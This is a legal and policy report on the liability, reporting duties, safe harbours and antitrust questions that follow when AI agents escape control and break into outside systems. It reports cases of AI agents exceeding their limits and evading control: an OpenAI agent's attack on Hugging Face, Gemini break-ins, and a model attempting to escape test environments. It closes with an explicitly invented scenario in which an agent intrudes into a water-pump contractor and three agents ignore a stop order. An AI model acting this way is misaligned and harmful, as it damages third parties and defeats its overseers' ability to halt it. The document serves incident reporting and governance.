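Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026), in *AI Gone Rogue*, a law firm's alert to clients, suggest a way round the problem. One CFAA offence covers a person who intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation and "recklessly causes damage". They argue that it could be reckless to switch off a model's safeguards, tell it to exploit software and leave it a route to the internet. However, recklessness is enough only for the damage, and the access must still be intentional.

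The two precedents they cite don't remove this difficulty. In 1991 an appeals court upheld the conviction of Robert Morris, whose self-copying program had spread across thousands of computers and done more damage than he intended. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, asks how OpenAI's case differs, since the Morris worm was also an experiment that escaped. One difference is that Morris designed his program to enter other people's computers, while OpenAI meant its agents to attack only test targets. In the other case, a court let a customer's claim proceed against Porsche over a remote software update that had damaged his car, but Porsche had sent that update deliberately.

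A developer's legal position gets weaker after its first incident. Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer Johnson interviewed, thinks only the first company could plausibly say it didn't know its agents might do this. That makes recklessness easier to prove, but knowing that something may happen again isn't the same as intending it. Frequent reports could still strengthen the case against a developer, because each one records what the developer knew and when.

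On August 3, Cohen and colleagues wrote that no court had decided how to measure intent when an AI system causes an intrusion. Two days later, the headline of Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit* (2026) summarized a federal appeals court ruling as meaning that an AI agent can't violate hacking law, but "you might". *AI Agents Hacking Escapes CFAA Charges Due to 1986 Law* (Mills, 2026) reports that no prosecutor had charged OpenAI by October 13, and that Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy had introduced a bill to extend the CFAA to "AI agent operators".

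An executive order of June 2, 2026 adds some pressure by directing the attorney general to prioritise CFAA cases against anyone who uses AI to access computers illegally. The order doesn't change what prosecutors have to prove, so a conviction for a first, unintended incident still seems unlikely. An investigation is more likely, and can be expensive even if it ends without charges.

### Negligence and other civil claims

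Victims can also sue under the CFAA, but they have to show that somebody violated it, so they face the same problem with intent. Legal scholars quoted in The Straits Times' *When rogue AI launches a cyberattack, who is legally responsible?* consider negligence claims more promising. A plaintiff would have to show that the developer failed to take reasonable care and that this caused foreseeable harm.

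An employer is normally liable for wrongs its employees commit in the course of their work, even if it hired and trained them carefully. Weil explains in *Who should be responsible for OpenAI's hack of Hugging Face?* that this rule doesn't apply to AI agents, because the law treats them neither as employees nor as persons with duties. Hugging Face would therefore have to prove that OpenAI or its staff were careless. Its best argument would be that OpenAI shouldn't have relaxed the safeguards, but OpenAI could reply that it needed to find out what a less restricted model could do.

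Weil adds that nobody has settled what counts as reasonable care in testing such a model, and that the developer holds most of the evidence. A detailed incident report would give the plaintiff some of that evidence. Reporting a near-miss is risky for the same reason, even though nobody can sue over an event that harmed no one. If an agent later escapes through a similar gap, the report shows that the developer could have foreseen the escape.

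One developer's report can also affect other developers. Independent Tribune's *When AI goes rogue* notes that if such breaches became more frequent, plaintiffs could more easily argue that they were foreseeable. Developers can't avoid this by keeping quiet about their own incidents, because courts can consider other developers' incidents too.

Hugging Face's chief executive said on July 31 that his company wouldn't take legal action at that time, but he didn't rule out doing so later. He also called for a way to hold companies accountable.

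### Regulators, Congress and shareholders

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair or deceptive business practices. It could call an agent's break-in unfair to the victim, or a developer's claims about its safeguards deceptive, without proving that anyone intended the break-in. The FTC usually has to obtain an order against a company first, and can seek fines only if the company breaks it.

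Reuters reported on September 30 that an FTC official had confirmed an investigation of Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers. Axios reported that this investigation had begun before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, so it does not appear to have been a response to that disclosure. Scrutiny more clearly followed disclosure in the Senate, where, according to Axios, Hawley opened an investigation of OpenAI over the breach in September, after the company had published its technical report. California's subpoena and lawsuit came later.

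These cases show that disclosure doesn't end official scrutiny, but not that silence would have prevented it. Hugging Face had announced the attack before OpenAI came forward, and its investigators had found one of OpenAI's server names. Google said nothing publicly about Gemini's three break-ins, and the press reported them anyway. Better evidence would be a case where a developer told an agency about an incident in confidence and then faced a penalty based on its report, but no such case is public.

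Shareholders of a listed company can sue if it misled them about something important and they lost money when the truth came out. They can also accuse the directors of ignoring obvious warnings. A confidential report helps the shareholders' case if it contradicts what the company was telling investors at the time. The company can reduce this risk by having the same people check both the report and the public statement.

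### What the 2015 Information Sharing Act protects

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 (the 2015 Information Sharing Act) protects companies that voluntarily share "cyber threat indicators" and "defensive measures" with the government or each other. It also protects some monitoring of a company's own systems and includes an antitrust exemption. The table lists the main protections and how far they help a source developer.

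| Subject | What the Act provides | Limit for a source developer |
|---|---|---|
| Lawsuits | Nobody can sue a company for sharing that follows the Act | Victims can still sue over the incident itself |
| Public-records requests | Federal and state agencies don't have to release the information | The victim can still publish what it knows |
| Privilege and trade secrets | Sharing with the federal government doesn't waive either | A document that was never privileged gains nothing |
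| Regulation | Agencies can't use the information to regulate a company's "lawful activities" | A break-in may not be a lawful activity |
| Criminal cases | The government may use the information to investigate and prosecute certain crimes, including CFAA offences | The main criminal risk remains |

The Washington think tank CNAS (2026) describes the protection against regulators more broadly, as a ban on using shared information against companies in regulatory proceedings. That summary is fair for a hospital that reports an attack by criminals, but a developer whose agent was the intruder shouldn't rely on it, because the word "lawful" limits the protection.

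CNAS notes that the Act also gives stronger protection from lawsuits to information that companies share through designated channels of the Department of Homeland Security, which includes CISA. In the Key Practices, NIST, NSA and CISA ask developers to send details of control incidents to CAISSI and NSA, which are outside that department. A developer that wants the stronger protection should send qualifying information through CISA's channel first, and ask in writing how the other agencies will treat their copy.

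### Lapses and current status

The Act is in force in early December 2026 but expires on December 11 unless Congress renews it. *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (EconoTimes, 2026) traces that date to Public Law 119-103, approved on September 2. *Thune Kicks Off Process For Senate Vote On Megabill* (Richman, 2026) reported on December 4 that senators were still negotiating the government funding bill, also due by December 11. Readers after that date will need to check whether Congress renewed the Act.

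The Act originally ran for ten years, to September 30, 2025. It lapsed from October 1 to November 12, 2025 and again from January 31 to February 3, 2026, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026), which takes the dates from CISA's guidance. Congress ended each lapse with a short extension. The second extension ran to September 30, 2026, and the September law extended the Act to December 11.

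The February extension of the Act, often called CISA 2015, applied retroactively from September 30, 2025, according to *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September*. A company that shared information during the lapses may therefore be protected, but it couldn't have known that when it decided to share. If the Act lapses again, companies can still share information, but the Act will protect only what they shared before the lapse.

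Most of Congress supports a longer renewal. The House's annual defence bill would extend the Act through 2035, and 35 business associations asked negotiators on November 1 to keep that provision, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*. Rand Paul, the Republican chairman of the Senate Homeland Security Committee, has been the main obstacle in the Senate. Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) reports that he wants any long-term renewal to stop officials from pressing social media companies to restrict speech. On December 3, the Senate's majority leader hoped to pass the defence bill together with the funding bill, so one vote could decide whether the Act is renewed or expires.

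It is hard to tell how much the uncertainty has affected sharing. Michael Daniel, who leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, a group of companies that exchange threat information, told Roll Call that he hadn't seen "too much change" in the absence of a long-term extension, though the Act's uncertain status may have discouraged newcomers. An AI developer reporting its first control incident is more like a newcomer than like his members, who already have agreements and habits of sharing.

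### Whether evidence from an AI agent qualifies

The Act's protections apply only to information that meets its definition of a cyber threat indicator or a defensive measure. A cyber threat indicator is information necessary to describe or identify, among other things, a way of defeating a security control, a security vulnerability, or the harm an incident caused. A defensive measure is something that, when applied to an information system, detects, prevents or mitigates a known or suspected threat or vulnerability.

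The Act defines a threat as an action on or through an information system that may result in an unauthorised effort to harm its security. The definition has no explicit requirement that a person perform or intend the action. An agent's break-in therefore seems to fit, although Congress wrote the definition before anyone used such agents. The table applies this definition to some typical evidence, but no court has decided these questions.

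| Evidence | Does it qualify? |
|---|---|
| Log entries showing how an agent got into a victim's database | Probably, as an indicator: they describe a way of defeating a security control |
| The full log, including thousands of harmless actions | Only in part: much of it isn't "necessary" to describe the threat |
| The agent's stated reasoning | Possibly, if it explains the method; less likely if it shows only why the agent chose the target |
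| A training flaw that rewarded agents for breaking in | Uncertain |
| A rule that detects or blocks the same behaviour | Probably, as a defensive measure |
| A false tip to the police | Probably not: it didn't threaten an information system |

The training flaw is the hardest case. The Act defines a security vulnerability as any attribute of hardware, software, a process or a procedure that could help defeat a security control. A developer could argue that its training process has such an attribute because it produced a model that defeats controls. An opponent could reply that the term covers weaknesses in the system under attack, not flaws in the attacker's training. The dispute matters because the explanation of the flaw may be the most useful part of the report for other developers.

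Daniel thinks the existing definitions could cover much of what AI requires, but would benefit from an update to mention, for example, distillation attacks, which copy a model's abilities by training another model on its answers. The House bill would add a definition of AI. Until Congress settles the matter, a developer can put the technical indicators in one document and the account of its training and decisions in another, so that doubts about the second don't affect the first. The developer must also remove personal information that it knows is unrelated to the threat.

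### Other protections for reports

A company that voluntarily gives CISA information about the security of critical infrastructure can ask for it to be treated as Protected Critical Infrastructure Information (PCII). According to Infosecurity Magazine, this can protect an incident report from public disclosure. The company has to request the protection and the information has to qualify, and a report about an AI laboratory's internal test might not qualify.

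CIRCIA's protections would be the most useful in court, because nobody could use a report as evidence or demand it from the company during a lawsuit. Congress wrote them for the organisations that CISA's pending rule will cover and extended them to voluntary reports. Until the rule takes effect, though, a developer should get legal advice before relying on them.

| Protection | PCII | CIRCIA | California's SB 53 |
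|---|---|---|---|
| Exempt from public-records requests | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Others can't use the report in a civil suit | Yes, if the company submitted it in good faith | Yes; this includes drafts written only for the report | No such rule |
| Regulators can't use it against the company | Largely | Yes, if they learned the facts solely from the report | No such rule |
| Prosecutors can't use it | No | No | No such rule |

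None of these laws protects the underlying facts from disclosure. A plaintiff who can't obtain Alder's report can still demand its server logs and question its engineers under oath. SB 53 gives the least protection, since the state attorney general enforces the act and may see the reports. Developers should also check the confidentiality rules in the amended text of New York's RAISE Act. Australia's limited-use rule restricts regulators much as CIRCIA does.

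### Privilege, privacy and secrets

Attorney-client privilege protects a company's confidential communications with its lawyers about legal advice, but not the underlying facts. Companies often have their lawyers hire the forensic investigators, hoping to keep the investigators' report privileged, but this can fail. In 2020 a federal court ordered Capital One to hand over a data breach report that its outside lawyers had commissioned, because the bank would have wanted much the same report for business reasons.

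The Key Practices do not address privilege. National Law Review advises companies to conduct investigations and after-action reports under their lawyers' direction where appropriate. If lawyers control everything, though, engineers may get the findings late or not at all. Keeping two sets of documents is safer. One is a factual account for engineers, victims and agencies, written as if a court will see it. The other contains the lawyers' view of who may be liable and stays with the people who need that advice. The company shouldn't give the second set to CAISSI or a victim, since most courts hold that showing a privileged document to one outsider waives the privilege against others.

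Privacy law can stop a company from sharing users' conversations. The Stored Communications Act restricts when some online services can give the government the content of customers' messages without legal process, such as a warrant. It isn't settled how far this covers conversations with an AI model. A service can voluntarily disclose messages in an emergency that threatens death or serious physical injury. While the 2015 Information Sharing Act is in force, it also permits companies to share qualifying indicators despite other laws. Privacy is less of an obstacle in many control incidents because the agent was doing an internal test with no outside user. When there is an outside user, the developer can send a record of the agent's actions immediately and preserve the user's messages until investigators obtain a warrant.

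A trade secret doesn't lose its protection just because the developer shows it to an agency in confidence, and federal employees who disclose one without authority can face prosecution. The developer should mark the secret parts and keep them out of the main report. If investigators need to examine model weights or training code, they can do so on the developer's machines without taking a copy.

Classified information can restrict what a developer shares, whether it comes from a government briefing or turns up in an agent's logs. An employee with a security clearance may learn in a briefing that a foreign state has used the developer's model against a particular company, but may not be allowed to warn that company. The employee can ask the agency for an unclassified version or ask it to warn the company directly. If an agent has copied what looks like classified material into its logs, the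 developer should restrict access to those logs, avoid making more copies and call the agency that owns the material. The developer can still report the rest of the incident through ordinary channels.

### The case for a safe harbour

A safe harbour would protect developers from punishment based on their own prompt and honest reports. Aviation is the usual model. Since 1976, pilots, air traffic controllers and others have sent confidential safety reports to NASA, which removes their names before sharing the lessons. NASA has no power to punish them, and the Federal Aviation Administration, which does have that power, generally can't use the reports in enforcement. It also waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the person reported it to NASA within ten days and meets a few other conditions.

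The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, consulted experts for *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026), and several of them named insufficient data sharing as a key challenge. According to Bureaucracy Times, the experts considered uncertainty about liability an important reason companies are reluctant to share information about AI tools, and one of GAO's policy options is long-term liability protection. EconoTimes reports that President Trump's AI task force discussed on November 12 how critical infrastructure operators could report attacks without fear of legal consequences, but it mentions no decision.

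The main objection to a safe harbour is that it could shield negligence. A developer could switch off its safeguards, let an agent break into a hospital, and file a report to escape the consequences. It would also have less reason to prevent the next incident. Weil argues that the law should instead make frontier developers strictly liable, like people who keep wild animals. They would have to pay for the harm their AI systems cause even if they had been careful.

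The aviation scheme addresses part of this objection by excluding accidents, crimes and deliberate violations. An AI version with the same limits would protect a developer that reported an unused internet connection in a test environment meant to be sealed, but not one whose agents had broken into Hugging Face. Congress could also exclude developers that report late, hide facts or fail to fix a problem they have reported before. Victims could keep their right to compensation and use the logs to prove their case. These limits would make the safe harbour fairer, but less attractive to a developer after a serious incident, when agencies need information most urgently.

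Strict liability and a safe harbour could work together. If a developer has to pay for the harm whether or not it was careless, admitting carelessness in a report adds less to its legal risk. The victim would still have to prove that the developer's agent caused the harm, so the developer might still want to hide its agent's role. A safe harbour could therefore require the developer to tell affected parties promptly.

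There is less evidence that legal fear delays reports. OpenAI said its Medicare notice was late because it wanted more facts, and it probably had no legal duty to report. Companies don't usually admit that their lawyers advised silence, so this explanation is weak evidence either way. Daniel's observation doesn't settle the question, because the 2015 Information Sharing Act was in force for most of the period he described. A safe harbour limited to near-misses would test this without taking anything away from victims, because agencies could count how many more reports they received.

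## Competition between developers and sharing among them

A safe harbour can protect a developer from courts and regulators, but not from its customers, investors and competitors. Suppose Alder AI announces that its agent broke into Norwick Freight. Everyone benefits from the warning, but Alder bears most of the losses. Customers may move to a rival that has kept quiet about similar incidents. Competitors can study Alder's testing methods for free and fix the same weakness in their own models.

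The first company to disclose tends to look worst, because outsiders can't tell whether it has more incidents or just searches harder for them. Anthropic reported that its model Opus 5.5 tried to escape a test environment in 1.5% of runs on adversarial tests that it couldn't complete any other way, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Probe Tens Of Thousands Of AI Model Security Incidents*. A buyer can't compare that rate with a rival's if the rival hasn't published one.

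Investors matter more when a company is about to sell shares. OpenAI and Anthropic both filed confidentially for stock-market listings in the summer of 2026, at valuations of $1 trillion or more, according to Clubic's *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir*. Bad news before a listing can lower the share price. But a company that sells shares to the public has to disclose its important risks, so a listing also makes it riskier to withhold bad news.

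### A simple calculation

A purely self-interested company discloses an incident when the cost of disclosing it is less than the cost of being caught concealing it multiplied by the probability of being caught. If disclosing would cost $20 million and being caught would cost $100 million, the company discloses only if it thinks the probability of being caught is above 20%.

Suppose Alder puts the probability at 10%. Concealment then costs it $10 million on average, half as much as disclosure, so it stays silent. The table shows how different policies would change its choice. All amounts are invented and in millions of dollars.

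| Policy | C | F | p | Average cost of concealment | Alder's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 100 | 10% | 10 | Stay silent |
| Deadline, with a fine of 1 | 20 | 101 | 10% | 10.1 | Stay silent |
| Deadline, with a fine of 300 | 20 | 400 | 10% | 40 | Disclose |
| More outside detection | 20 | 100 | 30% | 30 | Disclose |
| Safe harbour for companies that report | 8 | 100 | 10% | 10 | Disclose |
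| Safe harbour that also covers companies that get caught | 8 | 40 | 10% | 4 | Stay silent |

The penalty for missing a reporting deadline gives a company a reason to report. California's maximum of $1 million per violation lowers the break-even probability only from 20% to 19.8%. The EU's maximum of 3% of worldwide turnover would be $300 million for a company with a turnover of $10 billion, which lowers the break-even probability to 5%. A company would probably expect a smaller fine than the maximum. The penalty also applies only if the law covers the incident, and California officials said that the Hugging Face attack didn't meet the state's reporting threshold, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*. But a deadline can also reduce C, because reporting singles Alder out less if its rivals have to report too.

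Outside detection raises p, the chance of discovery. GovAI notes that the public learned of the recent incidents from independent researchers, breached companies and government evaluators as well as from developers. Discovery is also more likely when there are more victims. If three companies each have an independent 10% chance of tracing a break-in to Alder, the chance that at least one succeeds is 27%, enough to change Alder's choice. This pressure is weak when the victim notices nothing, as at the Medicare portal.

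The safe harbour in the table removes $12 million of legal costs and leaves $8 million of commercial costs. It works only if companies that keep quiet don't get it too, because otherwise F falls along with C and Alder's break-even point returns to 20%.

### What the calculation leaves out

The calculation includes only the effects on Alder. If Alder's warning would save other companies $200 million, its silence is very costly to society, but C and F stay the same.

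Alder also has more than two options. It can tell Norwick and CISA in confidence, which should harm it less than a public announcement. It can also wait to see whether anyone notices, or avoid finding out about incidents in the first place. If a deadline starts when a developer becomes aware of an incident, it has a reason not to search its old records, especially when a search like OpenAI's costs more than $500,000 a day. A reporting duty therefore works better alongside a duty to monitor.

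The more incidents a company hides, the more likely it is that at least one will come out. If it hides 50 and each has an independent 2% chance of coming out, the chance that at least one does is about 64%, and that discovery may prompt people to look for the rest. Mills (2026), in *Top AI companies probing tens of thousands of security incidents*, reported on September 26 that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were investigating incidents on that scale. According to Free Press Journal, most are not known to have caused harm outside the companies.

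Finally, the calculation describes a purely self-interested company, but the people in a company may have other motives. An engineer may leak an incident, and an executive may want to warn others however much it hurts the company. Self-interest also doesn't excuse breaking a reporting law.

### Which exchanges antitrust law allows

Developers could reduce the disadvantage of going first by sharing information about incidents with each other in confidence. But the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, prohibits agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, and a company's lawyers may worry about any meeting with rivals.

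In a joint statement of April 10, 2014, the Justice Department and the FTC said that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns, according to Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*. They meant technical material such as threat signatures and defensive measures, not prices, output, customers, costs or strategic plans. The statement describes how the two agencies enforce the law. It may persuade a court, but it doesn't stop a state or a private company from suing.

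The 2015 Information Sharing Act goes further than the 2014 statement by exempting private companies from antitrust law when, for cybersecurity purposes, they exchange cyber threat indicators or defensive measures, or help each other prevent, investigate or mitigate a cybersecurity threat. The exemption doesn't cover price-fixing, dividing up markets, boycotts, or exchanges of customer lists or plans for future competition. If the Act expires, companies will have to rely on ordinary antitrust law and the 2014 statement.

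The table applies these principles to AI developers. The ratings are rough, because antitrust cases depend heavily on their facts.

| Exchange or agreement | Risk | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Network addresses and methods an agent used in a break-in | Low | Technical information that helps others defend themselves |
| A flaw in testing software that several developers use | Low | The same |
| Results of joint safety tests | Medium | They may reveal what an unreleased model can do |
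| Release dates or spending on training | High | Rivals can plan around each other |
| A joint pause in training | High | Competitors agree to produce less |
| A promise to publish no more about incidents than the law requires | High | Competitors agree not to outdo each other |

The last row resembles a European case that Clubic describes. Carmakers cooperated on technology to reduce emissions, then agreed not to do better than the law required. The European Commission fined them about $1 billion.

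Lawyers disagree about whether joint pauses would violate antitrust law. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* warns that a court could treat one as an agreement to restrict output or slow innovation, and that existing laws on joint research offer only partial protection. David Lawrence, a former policy director of the Justice Department's antitrust division, argues that agreements that prevent a catastrophe increase output in the end. John Bergmayer of the advocacy group Public Knowledge replies that competition economists look first at whether an agreement reduces output, not at its stated purpose.

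After an incident, a developer can avoid much of this problem by telling its rivals about the flaw and leaving each company to decide for itself whether to pause. This is slower than a joint decision, and some rivals may not pause, but no company has to agree with a competitor about how much to produce.

### New guidance and a bill

As of autumn 2026, US antitrust officials had issued no new guidance on AI safety. The two antitrust agencies have had no general guidelines on cooperation between competitors since they withdrew the previous ones in December 2024. They asked for comments on a replacement in February 2026 but had not issued one by July, according to aicentral's *The "Safety" Cartel*.

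Officials seem more comfortable with guidance than with an antitrust exemption. Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's antitrust division, offered a meeting to any frontier developer with a concern, and in September his department was considering updated guidance, Mondaq reports. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said regulation combined with an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning large companies could use it to keep out smaller ones. Jonathan Kanter, Woodward's predecessor under President Biden, said legitimate cooperation on security needs no exemption.

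Whether developers say they need an exemption depends on what they want to do together. OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said the company needed no waiver for its safety talks with Anthropic and Google DeepMind, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety*. But Koenig (2026), in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, reported on October 7 that AI companies had asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption to allow a coordinated slowdown.

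U.S. Senators Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, introduced the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026) on July 23. The bill would let companies exchange information about certain AI security risks, including an AI system that evades its developer's control. Companies could also agree to delay or limit training, testing or release if they first gave the Justice Department written notice. They would not have to wait for the department's approval.

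Under the bill, a company that relied on the exemption would have to prove that it had acted in good faith and almost entirely for security. The attorney general could still ask a court to stop an agreement likely to increase the risks overall. The information-sharing exemption would not permit price-fixing or boycotts, but its list of exclusions omits two items from the 2015 Information Sharing Act, customer lists and plans for future competition. Companies could therefore discuss release plans more freely than they can now, as long as they could prove their good faith and security purpose.

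Sunny Gandhi of the advocacy group Encode AI supports the bill because developers that can coordinate without legal risk "lose the excuse for staying silent" (quoted by Senator Schiff's office, 2026). The calculation above suggests that some would still stay silent for commercial reasons.

It is unclear whether the bill will pass. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reported on September 17 that senators had secured a narrow exemption in the annual defence bill earlier in the year, before further negotiations. Bloomberg's source, cited by Asianet Newsable, said the same week that the Schiff-Banks bill was part of the defence bill. Congress hoped to pass the defence bill in December, so developers should check the final text.

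### The Frontier Model Forum's agreement

The main arrangement for sharing between developers is already running. In March 2025 the members of the Frontier Model Forum signed a voluntary agreement to exchange information about risks specific to frontier AI. The six members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The agreement covers three subjects:

- vulnerabilities, such as jailbreaks and poisoned training data;
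- threats, such as people trying to gain access to a model;
- dangerous capabilities, including help with weapons, offensive hacking and the ability to act autonomously.

Control incidents aren't a separate subject for sharing, but a developer could report the flaw or capability behind one. According to the Forum's May 2026 brief, recipients may use the information only for safety and security, such as improving safeguards or preparing for incidents. This restriction addresses the fear that rivals will use a disclosure to build better products, though the brief doesn't explain how members would detect such use.

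The evidence that members share information comes from the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, which reported in February 2026 that they had exchanged security vulnerabilities and collections of jailbreaks, and that this had supported improvements to their models. It gave no number of exchanges and no example of an incident that sharing had prevented. The breaches during Irregular's tests involved four of the six members, and Irregular says it alerted them. Whether they also warned each other isn't public.

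Agencies don't appear to receive the material that Forum members exchange. The Forum initially limited the exchange to members, and in May 2026 it was still exploring how to share with governments. Its slides, available from NIST, describe it as "not involved in mandatory incident reporting". Agencies may get some of the same information from individual companies. In June, Chris Meserole, who runs the Forum, told a House subcommittee that many developers have their own voluntary channels to the government, including to NIST's AI centre, then still called CAISI (Meserole, 2026, *Testimony of Chris Meserole*). He asked for clearer antitrust guidance and for existing channels to be strengthened before anyone builds new ones.

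### The missing AI-ISAC

The White House promised one of those new channels, an AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center (AI-ISAC), in its AI Action Plan of July 2025. Industries such as banking and healthcare already have similar centres, where members share warnings about attacks.

The government's AI-ISAC does not appear to have launched yet. On February 3, 2026, CISA's Nick Andersen described it as the subject of an "ongoing policy dialogue" and didn't know when it would be ready, according to Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* (2026). A private group has used the same name since October 2025 (AI-ISAC, *Artificial Intelligence Information Sharing & Analysis Center Launches*, 2025), so a developer should check which organisation it is dealing with.

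Other channels cover parts of the gap:

- Gold Eagle, a federal clearinghouse run by CISA, the Treasury and the Department of War, handles software flaws that AI models discover, according to Mondaq's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing*. It could take the flaw an agent exploited, but its purpose isn't to investigate the agent.
- ANCHOR-CI, a new Homeland Security council for critical infrastructure, lacks the liability protections that let companies speak freely in its predecessor, according to Health-ISAC's *DHS Revives Critical Infrastructure Threat Sharing, Without the Legal Shield Industry Wants*.
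- The Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE) would take confidential reports of AI incidents and near-misses. More than 120 technology organisations proposed it on August 4, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing*.

SAFE is the closest fit for control incidents. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs told Infosecurity Magazine that near-misses would be SAFE's most valuable material, because companies never publish cases where an agent tests a boundary and fails to cross it.

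### When commercial and public interests coincide

Developers have much more reason to share when they are the victims. On September 8, 2026, CISA, NSA and the FBI warned that Chinese companies were copying American models through distillation. MeriTalk reported that the agencies named DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies said these companies had sent millions of queries to versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024, and spread the queries across many providers to avoid detection.

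The agencies recommended watching for unusual accounts and prompts, subtly altering the answers given to suspected copiers, and sharing more information among model providers, cloud platforms and resellers. Each provider sees only part of a campaign, so a company that shares what it knows can expect useful information back. Reporting is also not very embarrassing, because somebody else did the copying. If sharing costs Alder $1 million and brings it warnings worth $5 million, it will share even if nobody could find out that it had withheld information.

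Distillation concerns the public as well as developers. Meserole told Congress that it can transfer a model's abilities without its safeguards, and that anyone can then misuse the copy if its maker releases it openly. In April, Bloomberg reported that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were already working together against Chinese copying. When asked about this cooperation, the Justice Department's acting antitrust chief at the time said only that his division monitors such matters, according to Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026). In October, members of both parties proposed that NIST write guidance on distillation (Johnson, *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*, 2026).

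The two interests don't match completely. Developers also want to keep out cheaper competitors, so a joint refusal to serve a suspected copier could look like a boycott. They can instead share the evidence and let each company decide whom to block. Defenders may also need the models that developers would like to see disappear. In July, American models blocked Hugging Face's forensic requests, so Hugging Face analysed the attack with GLM-5.2, a model from Z.AI, one of the companies the agencies named.

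## A worked example: the first fifteen days

During an incident, a developer has to contain the damage and work out its reporting deadlines at the same time. The incident and companies below are invented. Alder AI, the Californian developer from the earlier examples, is testing how well its unreleased model Alder 6 can attack software. It has 40 agents working in a network that should be able to reach only one outside site, for software updates. Alder counts as a large developer under California law, has signed the EU's code of practice, sells its models in New York and has no publicly traded shares.

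At 09:00 UTC on Monday, February 1, 2027, an Alder engineer finds that one agent has entered the systems of two outside companies. Tarrow Controls, in Ohio, maintains pumps for a utility called Linden Water over a remote connection. Weidental, in Frankfurt, rents out servers and has 400 employees. Nobody is hurt, but the other 39 agents are still running. It is 1am in California, 4am in Ohio and 10am in Germany.

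The agent was detected when it tried a decoy password. The Vanguard USA notes that the Key Practices recommend such decoys, or "canaries", for detecting agents that have gone beyond their limits.

### Day one

| Time (UTC) | What happens | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| 09:04 | Alder cuts the agent's network connection and freezes its machine | How the agent got out |
| 09:08 | Alder suspends automatic deletion, two minutes after the system erased two test environments | What those two contained |
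| 09:10 | The incident lead orders the other 39 agents to stop, and 36 do | Why three keep running |
| 09:26 | Weidental's security desk answers Alder's call | Whether the agent left anything there |
| 09:30 | Tarrow doesn't answer, so Alder calls CISA, which finds Linden's night number | Whether the agent could reach the pumps |
| 09:50 | Linden's control room answers, disconnects Tarrow's link and runs the pumps by hand | Whether the agent changed any settings |
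| 10:00 | Alder sends its first written notices | |
| 10:21 | The last of the three agents stops; all three used a separate cloud account | |
| 10:40 | Linden gets through to Tarrow's owner | |
| 12:00 | Weidental confirms the intrusion and freezes a server the agent had started | What the agent read |
| 14:00 | Alder calls CAISSI | Why the agent did it |
| 15:00 | Tarrow confirms the intrusion from its own login records | Whether the agent used Tarrow's links to other utilities |
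| 20:00 | Linden finishes checking its pumps and finds no changed settings | |
| 21:00 | Alder sends an update that corrects the time of the Tarrow login from 06:45 to 05:58 | Why its own log was wrong |

The lead could call CISA without waiting for approval because the event scored 6 on the severity scale described earlier. It got two points each for bypassing a security control, reaching outsiders, and having agents still running in known places.

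In its first notices, Alder gives Tarrow and Linden the account name the agent used, asks them to keep the link off and save their logs, and says it doesn't know whether the agent sent commands to the pumps. It asks Weidental to freeze any unfamiliar server instead of deleting it. Alder sends CISA both notices and the location of the one agent still running. In its draft questions for voluntary reports, CISA asks for answers "to the best of your knowledge at the time of submission", so Alder can leave gaps in its report.

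California probably couldn't have ordered Alder to stop the three agents that kept running after the stop order. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) proposed on November 18 that the state be able to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency, and that companies report more kinds of incidents. These were recommendations, so a developer would need to check whether the legislature had since acted on them.

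### The deadlines

Mondaq advises companies to list the trigger, deadline and required contents of each reporting duty before an incident. Alder has such a list, and its lawyers fill in the times as they learn them. By the end of the first week it looks like this:

| Duty | Who reports | Trigger (UTC) | Due (UTC) | Does it apply? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIS2 early warning | Weidental | Confirms intrusion, Mon Feb 1, 12:00 | Tue Feb 2, 12:00 | Probably, if the incident is significant |
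| NIS2 notification | Weidental | Same | Thu Feb 4, 12:00 | Same |
| NIS2 final report | Weidental | Files notification, Thu Feb 4 | Thu Mar 4 | Same |
| EU data protection law | Weidental | Finds that the agent read customer details, Wed Feb 3, 14:00 | Sat Feb 6, 14:00 | Yes, unless the leak is unlikely to put anyone at risk |
| EU AI Act, five-day rule in the code | Alder | Learns its model was involved, Mon Feb 1, 09:00 | Sat Feb 6 | Disputed, because the model is still in testing |
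| CIRCIA | Tarrow, perhaps Linden | Tarrow reasonably believes it had an incident, Mon Feb 1, 15:00 | Thu Feb 4, 15:00 | Only if the final rule is in effect and covers the company and the incident |
| California SB 53, imminent danger | Alder | Finds the intrusion, Mon Feb 1, 09:00 | Tue Feb 2, 09:00 | Probably not |
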